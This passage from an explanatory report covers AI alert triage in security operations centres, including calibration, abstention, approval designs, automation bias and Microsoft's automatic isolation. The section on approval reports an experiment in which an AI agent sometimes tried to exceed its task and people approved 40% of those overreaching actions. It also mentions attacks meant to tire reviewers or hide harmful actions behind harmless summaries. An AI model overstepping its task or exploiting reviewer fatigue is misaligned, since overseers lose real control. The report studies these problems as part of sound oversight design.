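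A 2017 method called Transcend is meant to detect ageing while a classifier is in use. It compares each new app with past apps in the class the classifier has assigned it to. It then calculates the app's credibility, which is the share of those past apps that are at least as unusual as the new one. For example, if the classifier labels an app harmless but only 2% of past harmless apps were at least as unusual, Transcend sets the app aside for an analyst.

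*Transcending Transcend* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) argues that Transcend's first test was too easy because it joined two separate collections of apps, which made the newer apps look more different than they normally would. The paper's own test used a single collection covering five years. On that collection, the underlying classifier became worse than random in less than a year. Setting aside apps with low credibility let two versions of the method keep F1 on the remaining apps above 0.8 for two years. Setting apps aside according to the classifier's own probabilities helped very little.

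*Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) compared two collections of apps that covered the same years and both followed the earlier recommendations. All five classifiers scored higher on one collection than on the other. Likely causes include which store the apps came from and how many antivirus products had to flag an app before it counted as malware. The published rate at which a classifier ages therefore depends partly on how researchers assembled the data.

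Herzog and colleagues tested ten classifiers on a newer collection of 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024. Although they retrained each classifier every month with 400 newly labelled apps, all ten got worse over 30 months, losing 0.8 to 1.6 points of F1 a month. The best averaged an F1 of only 43.5%. On older collections, the classifiers they retested mostly held steady or improved. *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the 2018 work, also found that retrained classifiers may not stay consistent.

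A team can retrain a model on a schedule or when there are signs of drift. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Andreopoulos and Stamp, 2026) compares both approaches with no retraining. It concludes that software can detect drift accurately and that a team could easily automate the whole update process. But retraining changes what the scores mean, so the team has to make a new calibration table each time. Most of this evidence comes from Android apps, for which researchers have large, timestamped collections, so a SOC can't assume that its own alert classifier will age at the same rate.

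### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of plausible labels instead of a single verdict, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the correct label. Suppose a team accepts a 1% error rate and has 999 labelled alerts that it did not use to train the model.

1. For each of the 999 alerts, the team calculates an error score, which is one minus the probability the model gave to the correct label. If the model gave a real attack a probability of 0.80 of being malicious, its error score is 0.20.
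2. The team sorts the error scores from lowest to highest and takes the 990th as its cut-off. In general, with n examples and a permitted error rate α, the position is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Suppose the 990th score is 0.97.
3. For a new alert, the software keeps every label whose error score would be 0.97 or less. In other words, it keeps any label with a probability of at least 0.03.
4. The software acts only if "malicious" is the sole label left.

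If the model gives "malicious" a probability of 0.99 and "harmless" 0.01, only "malicious" remains and the software can act. At 0.90 and 0.10, both labels remain and an analyst has to decide. With a lower cut-off, the set of remaining labels can also be empty. The method in *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (Li, 2026) sends an alert to an analyst whenever the set does not contain exactly one label.

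The guarantee holds if the new alert comes from the same source as the other 999, because its error score is then equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000. The score therefore has at least a 99% chance of falling within the cut-off, in which case the correct label is in the set. This is true however good or bad the model is, but a poor model leaves both labels in the set more often, so analysts get more of the alerts.

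A 99% guarantee covers all alerts together, and nearly all of them are harmless, so the share of automatic actions that are right can be far below 99%. Suppose 100 of 100,000 alerts are attacks. A 1% error rate allows 1,000 wrong sets, and all of them could belong to harmless alerts and contain only "malicious". If the software acts on those 1,000 alerts and on 90 of the attacks, only 90 of its 1,090 actions are right, about 8%. Even software that labelled all 100 attacks harmless could stay within the permitted error rate.

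Li found a milder version of this problem. In tests on network traffic with a target of 95%, the set contained the correct label only 48% to 60% of the time for some rare types of attack, although the overall figure was close to the target. Setting a separate cut-off for each label raised the worst results to 98% and 94%, but made the sets larger in one of the two collections.

Setting a separate cut-off for each label requires many examples of each. For an error rate of 1% on attacks, a team needs at least 99 known attacks, but the Illinois centre had 11 successful ones in four years. To limit false alarms to one per 10,000 harmless alerts, the team needs at least 9,999 harmless examples. Even then, the share of alarms that are real attacks (precision) depends on how common attacks are.

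The guarantee also assumes that new alerts resemble the old ones, but an attacker can make them differ. Li randomly altered traffic features that a sender controls, such as the number of packets and the length of a connection. On one dataset, the sets were supposed to contain the correct label 95% of the time, but did so only 39% of the time after small changes and 36% after larger ones. On another dataset, the figure fell to about 84%.

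Recalibrating on traffic with the same kind of changes restored the 95%. But on the first collection, the average set contained more than four of the five possible labels after recalibration, so an analyst would still have had to do nearly all the work. Recalibration also requires the defender to know how the attacker will alter the traffic. Even after recalibration, an attacker who could repeatedly query the model's scores lowered the figure by up to 19 points.

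Li's best defence was to use only features the sender cannot influence. In 180 attempts, no attack changed the model's input, though accuracy on ordinary traffic fell by 7 to 14 points. The attacks all targeted tables of measurements, and an attacker might not be able to produce real traffic to match every change.

### Refusing to decide

When conformal prediction leaves two labels, the software abstains, which means it passes the case to a person instead of deciding. Software can also abstain whenever its confidence is below a cut-off. A higher cut-off leaves fewer cases for the software to decide and should leave fewer errors among them.

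Sending the least certain apps to an analyst is worthwhile only if the software is least confident where it is most often wrong. Herzog and colleagues tested 16 measures of confidence by looking at the 400 apps each month that the classifier was least certain about, on average 12% of new apps. With every measure, at least two-thirds of the month's errors were among the other apps, which the software would still have decided by itself. The classifier with the best F1 was wrong on 13% of its most confident 1% of verdicts, compared with a typical error rate of about 8% over all apps.

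Abstaining lowered F1 on the remaining apps for nine of the 16 measures, because it removed correct malware detections faster than mistakes. The choice of measure could reverse the result even when the classifier's verdicts were identical. For the HCC classifier, F1 fell from 39% to 26% when abstention was based on the classifier's own probabilities, but rose to 43% when it was based on how poorly each app fitted the most similar apps in the training data.

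Transcend's credibility measure did best, raising F1 by 6 to 7 points, so the older idea still helps. The resulting F1 was at most 45%, far below the 80% that Barbero and colleagues reported on their earlier collection. This F1 covers only the apps the software kept, so it does not count malware that analysts may recognise among the apps passed to them. Nobody will review the software's mistakes on the apps it kept.

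Abstaining on 12% of cases would create far too much work for most SOCs. At the Illinois centre, analysts would have to review about 1,650 of the 13,764 daily alerts left after blocking, which would take nearly 140 hours a day at five minutes each. Abstaining on 1% would take between 11 and 12 hours. A team should therefore set the cut-off according to how many cases its analysts can handle, then monitor the actual workload. Herzog and colleagues reset the cut-off each month, aiming for 400 referrals, but one measure still referred about 24% of apps, twice the intended share.

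### Confidence that a language model states

A language model will give a percentage if asked for one. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that the model has learned how people express confidence, which is different from learning how often they are right.

Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models on general tasks and found them overconfident on average. They were more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest. If the same holds for triage, a high confidence score is least reliable on the alerts that are hardest to judge.

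A more accurate model may not state its confidence more reliably. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang et al., 2026) tested 15 frontier models using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong). An answer given with 0.95 confidence scores 0.0025 if it is right and 0.9025 if it is wrong, so the measure penalises confident mistakes heavily. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models with reasonable accuracy scored worse than a baseline of random guesses with suitably low confidence.

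Measured calibration errors on security tasks are often large. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) tested models' stated confidence that the code they had written was secure. The expected calibration error was 0.46 to 0.48 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.41 to 0.42 for Qwen3-Coder-Next and about 0.25 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Making the models' output more or less random hardly changed these errors. A company that skipped human review whenever stated confidence was at least 0.8 would let some insecure code through unread, and a SOC that closed alerts on the same basis would take a similar risk.

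Mezzi and colleagues had GPT-4o extract facts from 350 threat reports, such as which group was responsible and which vulnerabilities it used. Instead of asking the model how confident it was, they multiplied the probabilities it had assigned to each piece of its answer. The expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.13 to 0.28, depending on the type of fact, and adding worked examples to the instructions raised it for all four types. The highest ECE was 0.91, when the model had been trained further and had to recall from memory which vulnerabilities a group had used. Its confidence on that task had almost no connection with its accuracy.

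Some estimates are much better calibrated. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), language models predicted how often AI agents would succeed on three sets of cybersecurity tasks, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of only 0.016 to 0.041. But the models could see other agents' results, so they were estimating a rate from comparable cases rather than judging their own answers. An agent might therefore give better confidence scores if it could see how often similar alerts had turned out to be real.

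None of these tests covered alert triage, and several of the models are old. Still, a SOC has no good reason to take an agent's "95% confident" at face value. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* describes AIDA, a system in which the investigator sends the judge its stated confidence along with its proposed verdict, so a badly calibrated number could influence the final decision.

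A team can compare the agent's stated percentage with outcomes, as it would any other score. If the agent is right only 60% of the time when it states 95%, the software can substitute 60%. That correction may stop working when the vendor changes the model or someone rewrites the instructions. It also can't help if the agent gives nearly every alert the same number.

### What to show beside a score

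An analyst who sees only "0.97" cannot tell whether any of these problems applies. The tool in the calibration example would be more useful if it displayed "56 of the last 80 alerts with scores above 0.9 were attacks", with the date of the check. That count may no longer hold if the check is old, or if the model has been updated, a detection rule has been added or the number of alerts has changed greatly since then.

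Each score should come with a list of the evidence behind it, grouped by origin. For the malicious invoice, that might be one sensor record of Word starting PowerShell and two warnings about the sender from the same supplier. The analyst can then see that these three items amount to two independent pieces of evidence. The list would also show whether a "harmless" verdict meets AIDA's stricter standard for closing an alert. It should include missing sources, such as "two directory servers not collected", because a score can't reflect records that never arrived.

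The display should also show how closely the alert resembles past cases and how those cases ended. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) describes an existing method, CADE, that flags files unlike earlier ones and explains what is new about them. A poor match is a good reason to distrust the score, but analysts should take only a little reassurance from a close one. When Herzog and colleagues tested CADE on the 1% of apps that most resembled its training data, it was wrong about 17% of the time, twice the typical error rate.

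## Choosing what the analyst approves, vetoes or reviews

A clear display helps only if the analyst has a real chance to act on it. That chance depends on what the software does before the analyst looks and what it does if nobody looks.

### Four designs

With prior approval, the software proposes a response and waits for an analyst to approve it. With a veto period, it announces the response and carries it out after, say, five minutes unless someone objects. With later review, it acts at once and an analyst checks every action afterwards. With full automation and sampled audit, it acts at once and staff check only a random sample of actions.

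| Design | Delay | Work for analysts | Failure to expect | Suitable actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | Until an analyst decides | Every case, urgently | The queue grows, or analysts approve without reading | Rare actions that are costly or hard to reverse, such as isolating a directory server |
| Action after a veto period | Fixed, for example five minutes | Every case, very quickly | Nobody is watching when the period ends | Disabling a service account whose owner is on call and can spot a mistake at once |
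| Action with later review | None | Every case, but within hours | The harm is done before the review, or the review becomes a formality | Easily reversed actions, such as isolating an ordinary laptop |
| Full automation with sampled audit | None | A small sample | Rare mistakes fall outside the sample | Cheap, frequent actions, such as making a user sign in again |

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reproduces a well-known scale with ten levels of automation. At level 5, the system acts only if the analyst approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the analyst vetoes the action within a limited time. If the analyst has stepped out and doesn't respond, a level 5 system takes no action against the attacker, while a level 6 system disconnects the user it suspects.

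A veto period also gives an attacker time. With the 29-minute average breakout time from the earlier example, an attacker would break out within five minutes in about 16% of cases. The delay is only useful if somebody can stop the action within those five minutes. ISACA's *RSA 2026 the agent revolution is already here* reports a 2026 poll in which 56% of respondents did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system in a security incident, and only 32% thought they could do it within an hour. Halting a whole system is harder than cancelling one action, but a team should still time a real cancellation before it relies on a veto.

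More than one design can apply to the same case. Aaron Bugal of the security company Sophos told PCQuest that software can stop a user from opening further sessions before an investigation is complete, although this sometimes interrupts legitimate work.

### When approval stops being oversight

Suppose software sends 30 approval requests an hour to three analysts, who need ten minutes for each. Together they clear 18 an hour, so the queue grows by 12 an hour. After eight hours, 96 requests are waiting. If the analysts take them in order, a new request will wait five hours and 20 minutes, and nearly every real intruder will have moved elsewhere by then.

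The analysts could keep up by spending six minutes on each case instead of ten. A manager who watches only the length of the queue would see this as an improvement.

With two more analysts, the team could handle requests exactly as fast as they arrive on average, but it would have no spare time to clear the backlog after a busy spell. With six analysts, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about six minutes, assuming that requests arrive at random and take varying amounts of time to handle. Sending fewer requests is cheaper than hiring. If the software asked about only 15 cases an hour, the original three analysts would keep the average wait to about 14 minutes.

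Approval provides oversight only if the analyst has the time, information and authority to refuse. If analysts approve requests faster than anyone could open the evidence, or approve wrong requests as readily as correct ones, that suggests they have stopped reading, and their approval delays the response without adding protection. A high approval rate alone doesn't prove this, because the software may usually be right.

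People often approve actions they should reject. In an experiment described in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised an AI agent that sometimes tried to go beyond its task. Those who reviewed actions one at a time allowed 96 of the 238 overreaching actions that the software asked them about, or 40%. Approval at that standard would still stop six in ten wrong actions, which makes it useful but too unreliable to serve as a barrier.

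Among the first 94 people included in the analysis, participants who wrote their own rules beforehand blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who approved actions individually. This casts some doubt on the official advice to approve types of action in advance, but doesn't refute it, since a security team can discuss and test its rules for weeks. Someone should still try the rules on actions they are supposed to forbid.

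### Why people approve without reading

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity both identify approval fatigue as a core weakness of agents. Users get used to repeated confirmation prompts and begin to accept them without scrutiny.

Approval prompts are often too frequent or too uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents that work on users' files. User review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Similarly, an analyst who sees only the command for disabling an account isn't shown what effect that would have.

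For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations, all of whom had used language models. The practitioners rated over-reliance as the greatest of five risks, ahead of invented facts and data leaks. One SOC manager said that people find the model works for everyday tasks, so they use it for security and it works there too, until one day they skip the review because that is easier, and then skip it again. A few participants admitted that they did not always check the model's output.

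Most participants wanted the models to lean towards false positives and leave the final check to people. That makes sense for a single alert, but over a whole shift it lengthens the queue of requests, which makes careful checking less likely.

Attackers can exploit this pressure by setting off many harmless requests before the one that matters. The Singapore document cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers or show them a harmless-looking summary of a harmful action.

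### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. An analyst may follow wrong advice, for example by approving the isolation of a healthy server, or miss something because the tool didn't flag it. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers found both errors in aviation and monitoring tasks long before current AI. The opposite error is to reject good advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Target's team may have made this error in 2013, when it did not act on a correct alert.

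The International AI Safety Report also describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people who labelled data with an AI's help. They were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when they had a favourable view of AI, or when a correction took extra effort. A screen that lets analysts approve with one click but requires a written reason to refuse therefore encourages approval.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 civilians from nine countries who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The civilians' data came from a survey of 9,000 adults first reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023).

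Each participant saw ten pictures of aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the shape of the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The experimenters randomised whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing. The main comparison uses AI advice in the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer themselves.

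| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---:|---:|
| Trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected right advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

These percentages are shares of all trials, including those where that error was impossible. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8% of the time and civilians 18%, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI.

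The figures for rejected advice are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues say they selected cases in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer. But the cadets had about 519 easier rounds with AI advice, whether or not it contradicted them, and the comparison includes almost exactly that many trials. The count may therefore include people whose first answer was right and who kept it after the advice agreed. If so, 44% greatly overstates how often cadets rejected good advice.

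Military training may explain the cadets' lower rate of automation bias, but the experiment can't show that it does, because the groups differed in other ways. The cadets took part in 2025 and the civilians in 2022. The cadets were also better at the task, with 77% correct in practice compared with 52% for the civilians. The civilians were barely above chance, so they had good reason to take advice. The gap in automation bias remained after adjusting for practice scores, but five practice pictures are a rough measure of skill.

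Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5% compared with 4.6%), but the description made little difference to the civilians in this sample. This mildly supports showing analysts a tool's track record. The experiment did not test whether people miss things the AI fails to flag, which is probably the more dangerous error in a SOC.

### Do experts resist automation bias?

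Ziadeh and Knoche tried to explain why studies of automation bias disagree. They count nine studies that found it and four that did not, although their breakdown of the nine adds up to ten. Five of the studies that found it used online workers who had no stake in their tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two gave experts tasks unlike their jobs. The other three gave experts realistic tasks and found much weaker bias. All four studies that found no bias also gave experts realistic tasks.

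People may therefore rely on a machine mainly when they have no reason to do the work properly. This is encouraging for a SOC, but the comparison covers few studies, and their tasks also differed in difficulty. An analyst with 96 cases waiting is an expert doing a realistic task but, like an online worker, has an incentive to finish quickly.

Very few experiments have tested security analysts. In the best one, Bono's phishing trial, professional analysts missed far more malicious emails when the agent had wrongly called them harmless. The work was close to their normal job, although mistakes in the trial had no consequences.

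Other research with analysts mostly describes how they use AI. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) summarises a study of 3,090 queries that 45 SOC analysts put to language models over ten months. The analysts mainly wanted help interpreting technical records and writing clearly, and they made the decisions themselves. The paper also cites a study with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, in which summaries written entirely by a model often left out critical details or contained errors. Neither finding shows how often an analyst would approve a wrong action. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) proposes an experiment on alert triage with 25 graduate students and 15 practitioners, but leaves it for future work because of limited resources and the need for ethics approval.

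### What reduces over-reliance

The best-supported remedy is for people to reach their own judgement before they see the machine's. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people rely more on a recommendation when they see it first, and that those who form their own hypothesis first use the AI more appropriately and decide more accurately.

Asking analysts for their own judgement before showing them the system's does not fully prevent them from accepting its mistakes. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, a 2026 experiment, medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, the expert moved across a 25% threshold to agree with the AI. Twenty-nine of those changes corrected a mistake, while 38, about 7% of all assessments, abandoned a correct answer. Time pressure did not make such changes more common, but it did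 make the resulting errors larger.

Having analysts judge a case before they see the AI's answer also gives up much of the time the AI was supposed to save. In Bono's trial, most of the gain came from emails that analysts never had to read. A team can't ask for an independent judgement on everything, but it can ask for one on disruptive actions and on a random share of the rest.

Explanations have helped less reliably. Ziadeh and Knoche found that similar explanations made people more confident in one system and more doubtful in another. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which both simplistic and very demanding explanations encouraged misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI. People can easily mistake a fluent explanation for a correct one. The analysts in Bono's trial who followed false verdicts could see the agent's reasons. A link to the original record is more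 useful than further reasoning because the analyst can check it.

Showing people evidence against a recommendation has had mixed results. In some of the studies that Ziadeh and Knoche reviewed, people felt better informed and spent longer considering the recommendation. In others, it only added to their mental workload. I would show the analyst one or two strong points against a disruptive action and omit them from routine requests.

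Planted test cases show whether a reviewer is still paying attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes putting known errors into an agent's output and recording whether the user notices. The International AI Safety Report mentions similar "reliance drills". Neither reports evidence that the tests make people more careful, so for now they are a way to measure inattention. A small number of tests gives only a rough estimate. If analysts approve 8 of 20 planted requests, the true rate could be anywhere from 19% to 64%. The software also has to intercept any test request an analyst approves, so that the test doesn't isolate a healthy server.

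### Giving software more autonomy as it earns trust

Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, offer a formula for how much a system should do alone:

autonomy = 1 − (w₁ × complexity + w₂ × risk) × (1 − trust)

Every quantity runs from 0 to 1, and w₁ and w₂ are weights. Trust is a weighted average of the system's explainability, past performance and certainty. Human involvement is 1 − autonomy. The results correspond to five levels, from fully manual work at level 0 to almost no human oversight at level 4.

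Isolating a server, for example, might have a complexity of 0.4 and a risk of 0.9, each weighted 0.5. If trust is 0.3, autonomy is about 0.55, which is level 2, where the software waits for approval. If good results raise trust to 0.6, autonomy rises to 0.74, which is level 3, where the software acts alone and involves people only in unusual cases.

A system should have to earn its independence, but the formula applies this principle poorly. It uses a single number for risk, and a higher number always lowers autonomy. The cost rule treats the harm from a mistake as a reason to wait and the harm from a delay as a reason to act, so the two need separate numbers. The formula also contradicts the principle by giving a completely untrusted system an autonomy of 0.8 when the task's complexity and risk are both 0.2. It gives a completely trusted system full autonomy however dangerous the action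 is. Human involvement also doesn't always fall as autonomy rises, because someone who supervises hundreds of automatic actions can be very busy.

Mohsin and colleagues illustrate the framework with CyberAlly, an assistant built on an OpenAI language model. It worked with a team of ten defenders against four attackers in exercises on a simulated port. The attackers tried to falsify depth readings for ships, take over a conveyor belt that loads iron ore and disrupt a driverless train. The analysts checked everything CyberAlly produced at first, but by the last scenario it handled most routine work alone.

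The paper reports that false positives fell from 70% to 35%, investigation time from three hours to one, and average response time from eight hours to 90 minutes. But it describes no randomised comparison, so the defenders' growing experience could account for part of the improvement. CyberAlly had also learned from five earlier exercises in the same series, which probably made the simulated port easier for it than an unfamiliar company would be.

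More importantly, Mohsin and colleagues give no figure for attacks that CyberAlly or the analysts missed. They count it as a success that analysts checked its work less as the exercises went on, but the manager Thurner and colleagues interviewed described the same change as a danger. Planted errors could have shown whether the analysts had learned when to trust the assistant or had just stopped checking.

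### Can human approval scale?

At the RSA security conference in March 2026, several executives argued for relying less on people, according to IT Brew's *Will humans always be in the loop?* (2026). Francis deSouza of Google Cloud said that waiting for a person is too slow against an attack by AI agents. Emma Smith, Vodafone's head of security, said her company relies least on controls that depend on human behaviour. PayPal's Shaun Khalfan said it had already removed people from some high-confidence decisions. Google sells security products, but Vodafone and PayPal have less obvious reasons to exaggerate.

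Others at the conference were more cautious. Erez Yalon of the software security company Checkmarx doubted that organisations with immature security were ready to let AI control it. David Boda of Nationwide Building Society would not let an agent lead its defence today, but thought that might change.

The critics of approval are right if a person has to approve every decision, because no SOC could do that for a queue like the Illinois centre's. Sophos, which serves more than 60,000 customers, told PCQuest that autonomous functions already review and close over half of its cases. But approval is still practical for rare actions. If a company considers isolating a directory server twice a month, one person on call can give each request full attention. Microsoft similarly argues in the Singapore document that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to a reviewer.

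Randall Degges of the security company Snyk suggested that a company log the AI's decisions, have a person say whether they would have made the same ones, and remove that person as agreement approaches 100%. This is reasonable only if the reviewer decides before seeing the AI's answer, since otherwise over-reliance on the AI also produces agreement. The company also has to measure agreement separately for each type of action, because thousands of correctly closed harmless alerts could raise overall agreement to 99.9% even if the AI got half of its server isolations wrong.

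### Skills and responsibility

Junior analysts traditionally learn by triaging simple alerts, the first work that software takes over. Some practitioners interviewed by Thurner and colleagues said that only experts can reliably spot a model's mistakes, and inexperienced analysts tend to trust it more. One analyst feared that SOCs would produce a generation that depends completely on the models.

Evidence of lost skill comes mainly from medicine. The International AI Safety Report describes one study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI fell by 6% within three months of starting to use it. The drop is small, and nobody has shown the same effect in a SOC. But AI can also help people learn: one security chief told Thurner and colleagues that a language-model training system had made bringing in new staff much faster.

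*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends regular practice without AI and moving people between assisted and unassisted work. In a SOC, juniors could triage a few dozen past alerts a week without seeing the software's verdicts. This would teach them the job and also give the team independent answers to compare with the software's. But senior staff would have to spend time on feedback, which would reduce the saving from automation.

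It is also unclear who is responsible for an automatic action. A head of security asked Thurner and colleagues whether the analyst, the SOC manager, the security chief or the vendor is to blame when a model makes a mistake. European participants disagreed about the law. One was convinced that no regulations applied, while another considered regulations a "showstopper".

Requiring an analyst to click "approve" provides little real control if the analyst has six minutes per case and the prompt doesn't explain the consequences. Blaming that analyst for a bad approval protects whoever designed the queue. In TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, Markus Nispel imagines an agent that repairs a network fault at 2 a.m., within the limits it was given. If such a repair goes wrong, there is no approver to blame.

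People should answer for the decisions they actually make. The manager who lets software isolate laptops should answer for that policy, including the threshold and the cap. The owner of a system should answer for the estimate of what an interruption would cost. An analyst should answer for an individual approval only if they had the time and evidence to refuse it. The approver also shouldn't benefit from approving, as a shift leader would if their bonus depended on a short queue.

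### An approval screen for an executive's account

At 02:10, someone logs in to a finance director's account from a country where the company has no office. Two minutes later, a rule appears in the account that forwards emails containing the word "invoice" to an outside address. The software immediately ends the account's open sessions, suspends the rule and prompts an analyst to decide whether to disable the account.

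| Part of the screen | What the analyst sees |
|---|---|
| Evidence, by origin | Login system: correct password and an approved phone prompt. Email system: new forwarding rule. |
| Evidence against an attack | Travel system: the director flew to that country yesterday. The director's account can't edit travel records. |
| Missing data | Nothing from the director's laptop since 23:40 |
| Analyst's first judgement | Attack, harmless or can't tell, with the record that decided it. The rows below appear only after this answer. |
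| Track record | 14 of the last 40 similar cases were attacks; checked three weeks ago |
| Effect of disabling | The director loses email, files and payment approval, and can't sign a loan due at 06:00 |
| Narrower option | Leave email working, but block payment approvals and new forwarding rules |
| Reversal | The duty administrator can restore the account in five minutes, but not a missed loan deadline |
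| If nobody answers | The duty manager's phone rings at 02:20; the software disables the account at 02:40 |
| Decision | Disable, restrict or leave alone, each with one click and a short reason |

The cost rule sets the deadline. Suppose wrongly disabling the account would cost $40,000, mostly because of the loan. With the sessions closed, a real intruder might cause an extra $20,000 of loss during a short review. The software should act alone only if the probability of a real intrusion is above $40,000 / ($20,000 + $40,000), or 67%. The estimate from the track record is about 35%, so the software should wait. If nobody has answered by 02:40, the account will probably stay open until the morning shift. The extra loss might be $120,000, which lowers the threshold to 25%, so the software should disable the account. The director and the director's manager need to have agreed to this in advance.

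The travel record explains the login but not the forwarding rule. The analyst should phone the director at the number in the personnel system, because an intruder could have changed the one in the email signature. If the director doesn't answer, the analyst can choose the narrower option, which protects the company's money and leaves the director's email working while someone keeps calling.

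## Testing automatic responses and limiting their damage

A team that lets software isolate laptops or disable accounts without approval needs evidence that the software is usually right, and limits on the harm it can do when it's wrong. Microsoft's automatic attack disruption is a useful example because it acts without approval and Microsoft has published a figure for its precision.

### How Microsoft's attack disruption works

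Attack disruption is part of Defender XDR, which combines Microsoft's security products for computers, accounts, email and online applications. Microsoft says the software first groups related signals from these products into one incident. Suppose a laptop runs an odd script, and its user's account then tries to open files on 30 other machines. Either event could be harmless, but together they look like an intruder moving between machines. The software then works out which accounts and devices the attacker controls and acts against them.

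Microsoft Defender can automatically isolate or contain a device. Isolation makes the device's own sensor cut almost all network traffic except the connection to Microsoft's security service. Containment makes other computers that run Defender block communication with the device, which works even when the attacker's machine has no sensor. Defender can also disable an account in the organisation's directory, or contain the account, which leaves it enabled but makes protected computers block certain connections from it. Microsoft prefers not to rely on disabling alone, because an attacker who has taken over a directory server can override it.

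Two cases that Microsoft published in 2023 show that staff still have work to do after automatic containment. Ransomware attackers broke into an engineering company on a Sunday evening and, about half an hour later, tried to encrypt other computers from a machine without the Defender sensor. Defender had already contained the account they were using, so the protected computers blocked it. The attackers tried again that day with other accounts, and Defender protected those computers again. At a medical research lab, Defender contained an administrator's account at around 4 a.m., but staff still had to end the attackers' sessions on two servers and disable the account.

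A team's approval settings may not apply to every automatic response. Microsoft notes that its attack disruption feature still acts without approval on devices at the "semi" automation level, where some or all file removals wait for an analyst. To exempt a group of devices, the team has to choose "no automated response".

### The QNET incident

Microsoft added automatic device isolation to attack disruption in 2026 and illustrated it with an incident at QNET, a direct-selling company with a small SOC. According to Microsoft, a user opened a malicious file between 08:30 and 09:22. The file started mshta.exe, a genuine Windows program that can run scripts from the web, and mshta.exe fetched more malicious code from the attacker's server.

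| Time | What happened | Seconds since first alert |
|---|---|---:|
| 09:23:20 | Two detection engines raised alerts in the same second | 0 |
| 09:25:02 | The software chose to isolate the laptop | 102 |
| 09:25:16 | It started the isolation playbook | 116 |
| 09:25:28 | Isolation was complete | 128 |

The software spent four-fifths of the time deciding. It found one compromised laptop, with malicious code already running and no sign of spread, so it acted against the laptop. The two alerts were probably weaker evidence than two unrelated signals would have been, because both concerned the same activity on one machine, although Microsoft calls the two engines independent.

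Isolation seems to have been the right decision, and Microsoft saw no further malicious activity. If an intruder takes 29 minutes on average to move on, as in the earlier example, the chance that they do so within 128 seconds is about 7%. The chance rises to 29% if an analyst needs ten minutes to respond.

But the 128 seconds began with the first alert. Counting from when the user opened the file, the response took between 3.5 and 56 minutes. Elsewhere in the same account, Microsoft says the user opened the file at about 09:23:20, which would put the response time at just over two minutes. Faster containment can't recover time lost before detection. QNET is also a single success that the vendor chose to publish, and nobody knows what the attacker would have done next.

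### What 99% precision means

Microsoft says the software isolates a device only after a high-confidence verdict, with a threshold "maintained at 99% precision". In its documentation, Microsoft defines confidence as the precision of the detectors, measured on data from real customers. The figure therefore means that, across a group of past decisions, about 99 in 100 were against real attacks. It doesn't mean that each new case has a 99% chance of being real. Estimating that chance for each case would require calibrated scores.

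Microsoft doesn't say how many actions it counted, over what period or how the results varied between customers. It classifies detections as right or wrong by combining machine-learning outputs, correlation across its products and experts' judgements. If the signals that triggered an action also help to confirm it, some mistakes will count as successes.

Customers' complaints won't reveal every mistaken automatic response. Microsoft found that 44% of the accounts its attack disruption software had disabled were still disabled two weeks later, and took this as a sign that nobody needed them. That is plausible, but nobody would have complained if the software had wrongly disabled an unused account.

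Precision falls as attacks become rarer, so an average precision of 99% across customers may not hold for each one. A customer with a tenth of the average number of attacks, but the same amount of harmless activity that confuses the detectors, would have 9.9 correct actions for every wrong one instead of 99, a precision of about 91%. Precision could be even lower at a software company whose developers often run unusual scripts.

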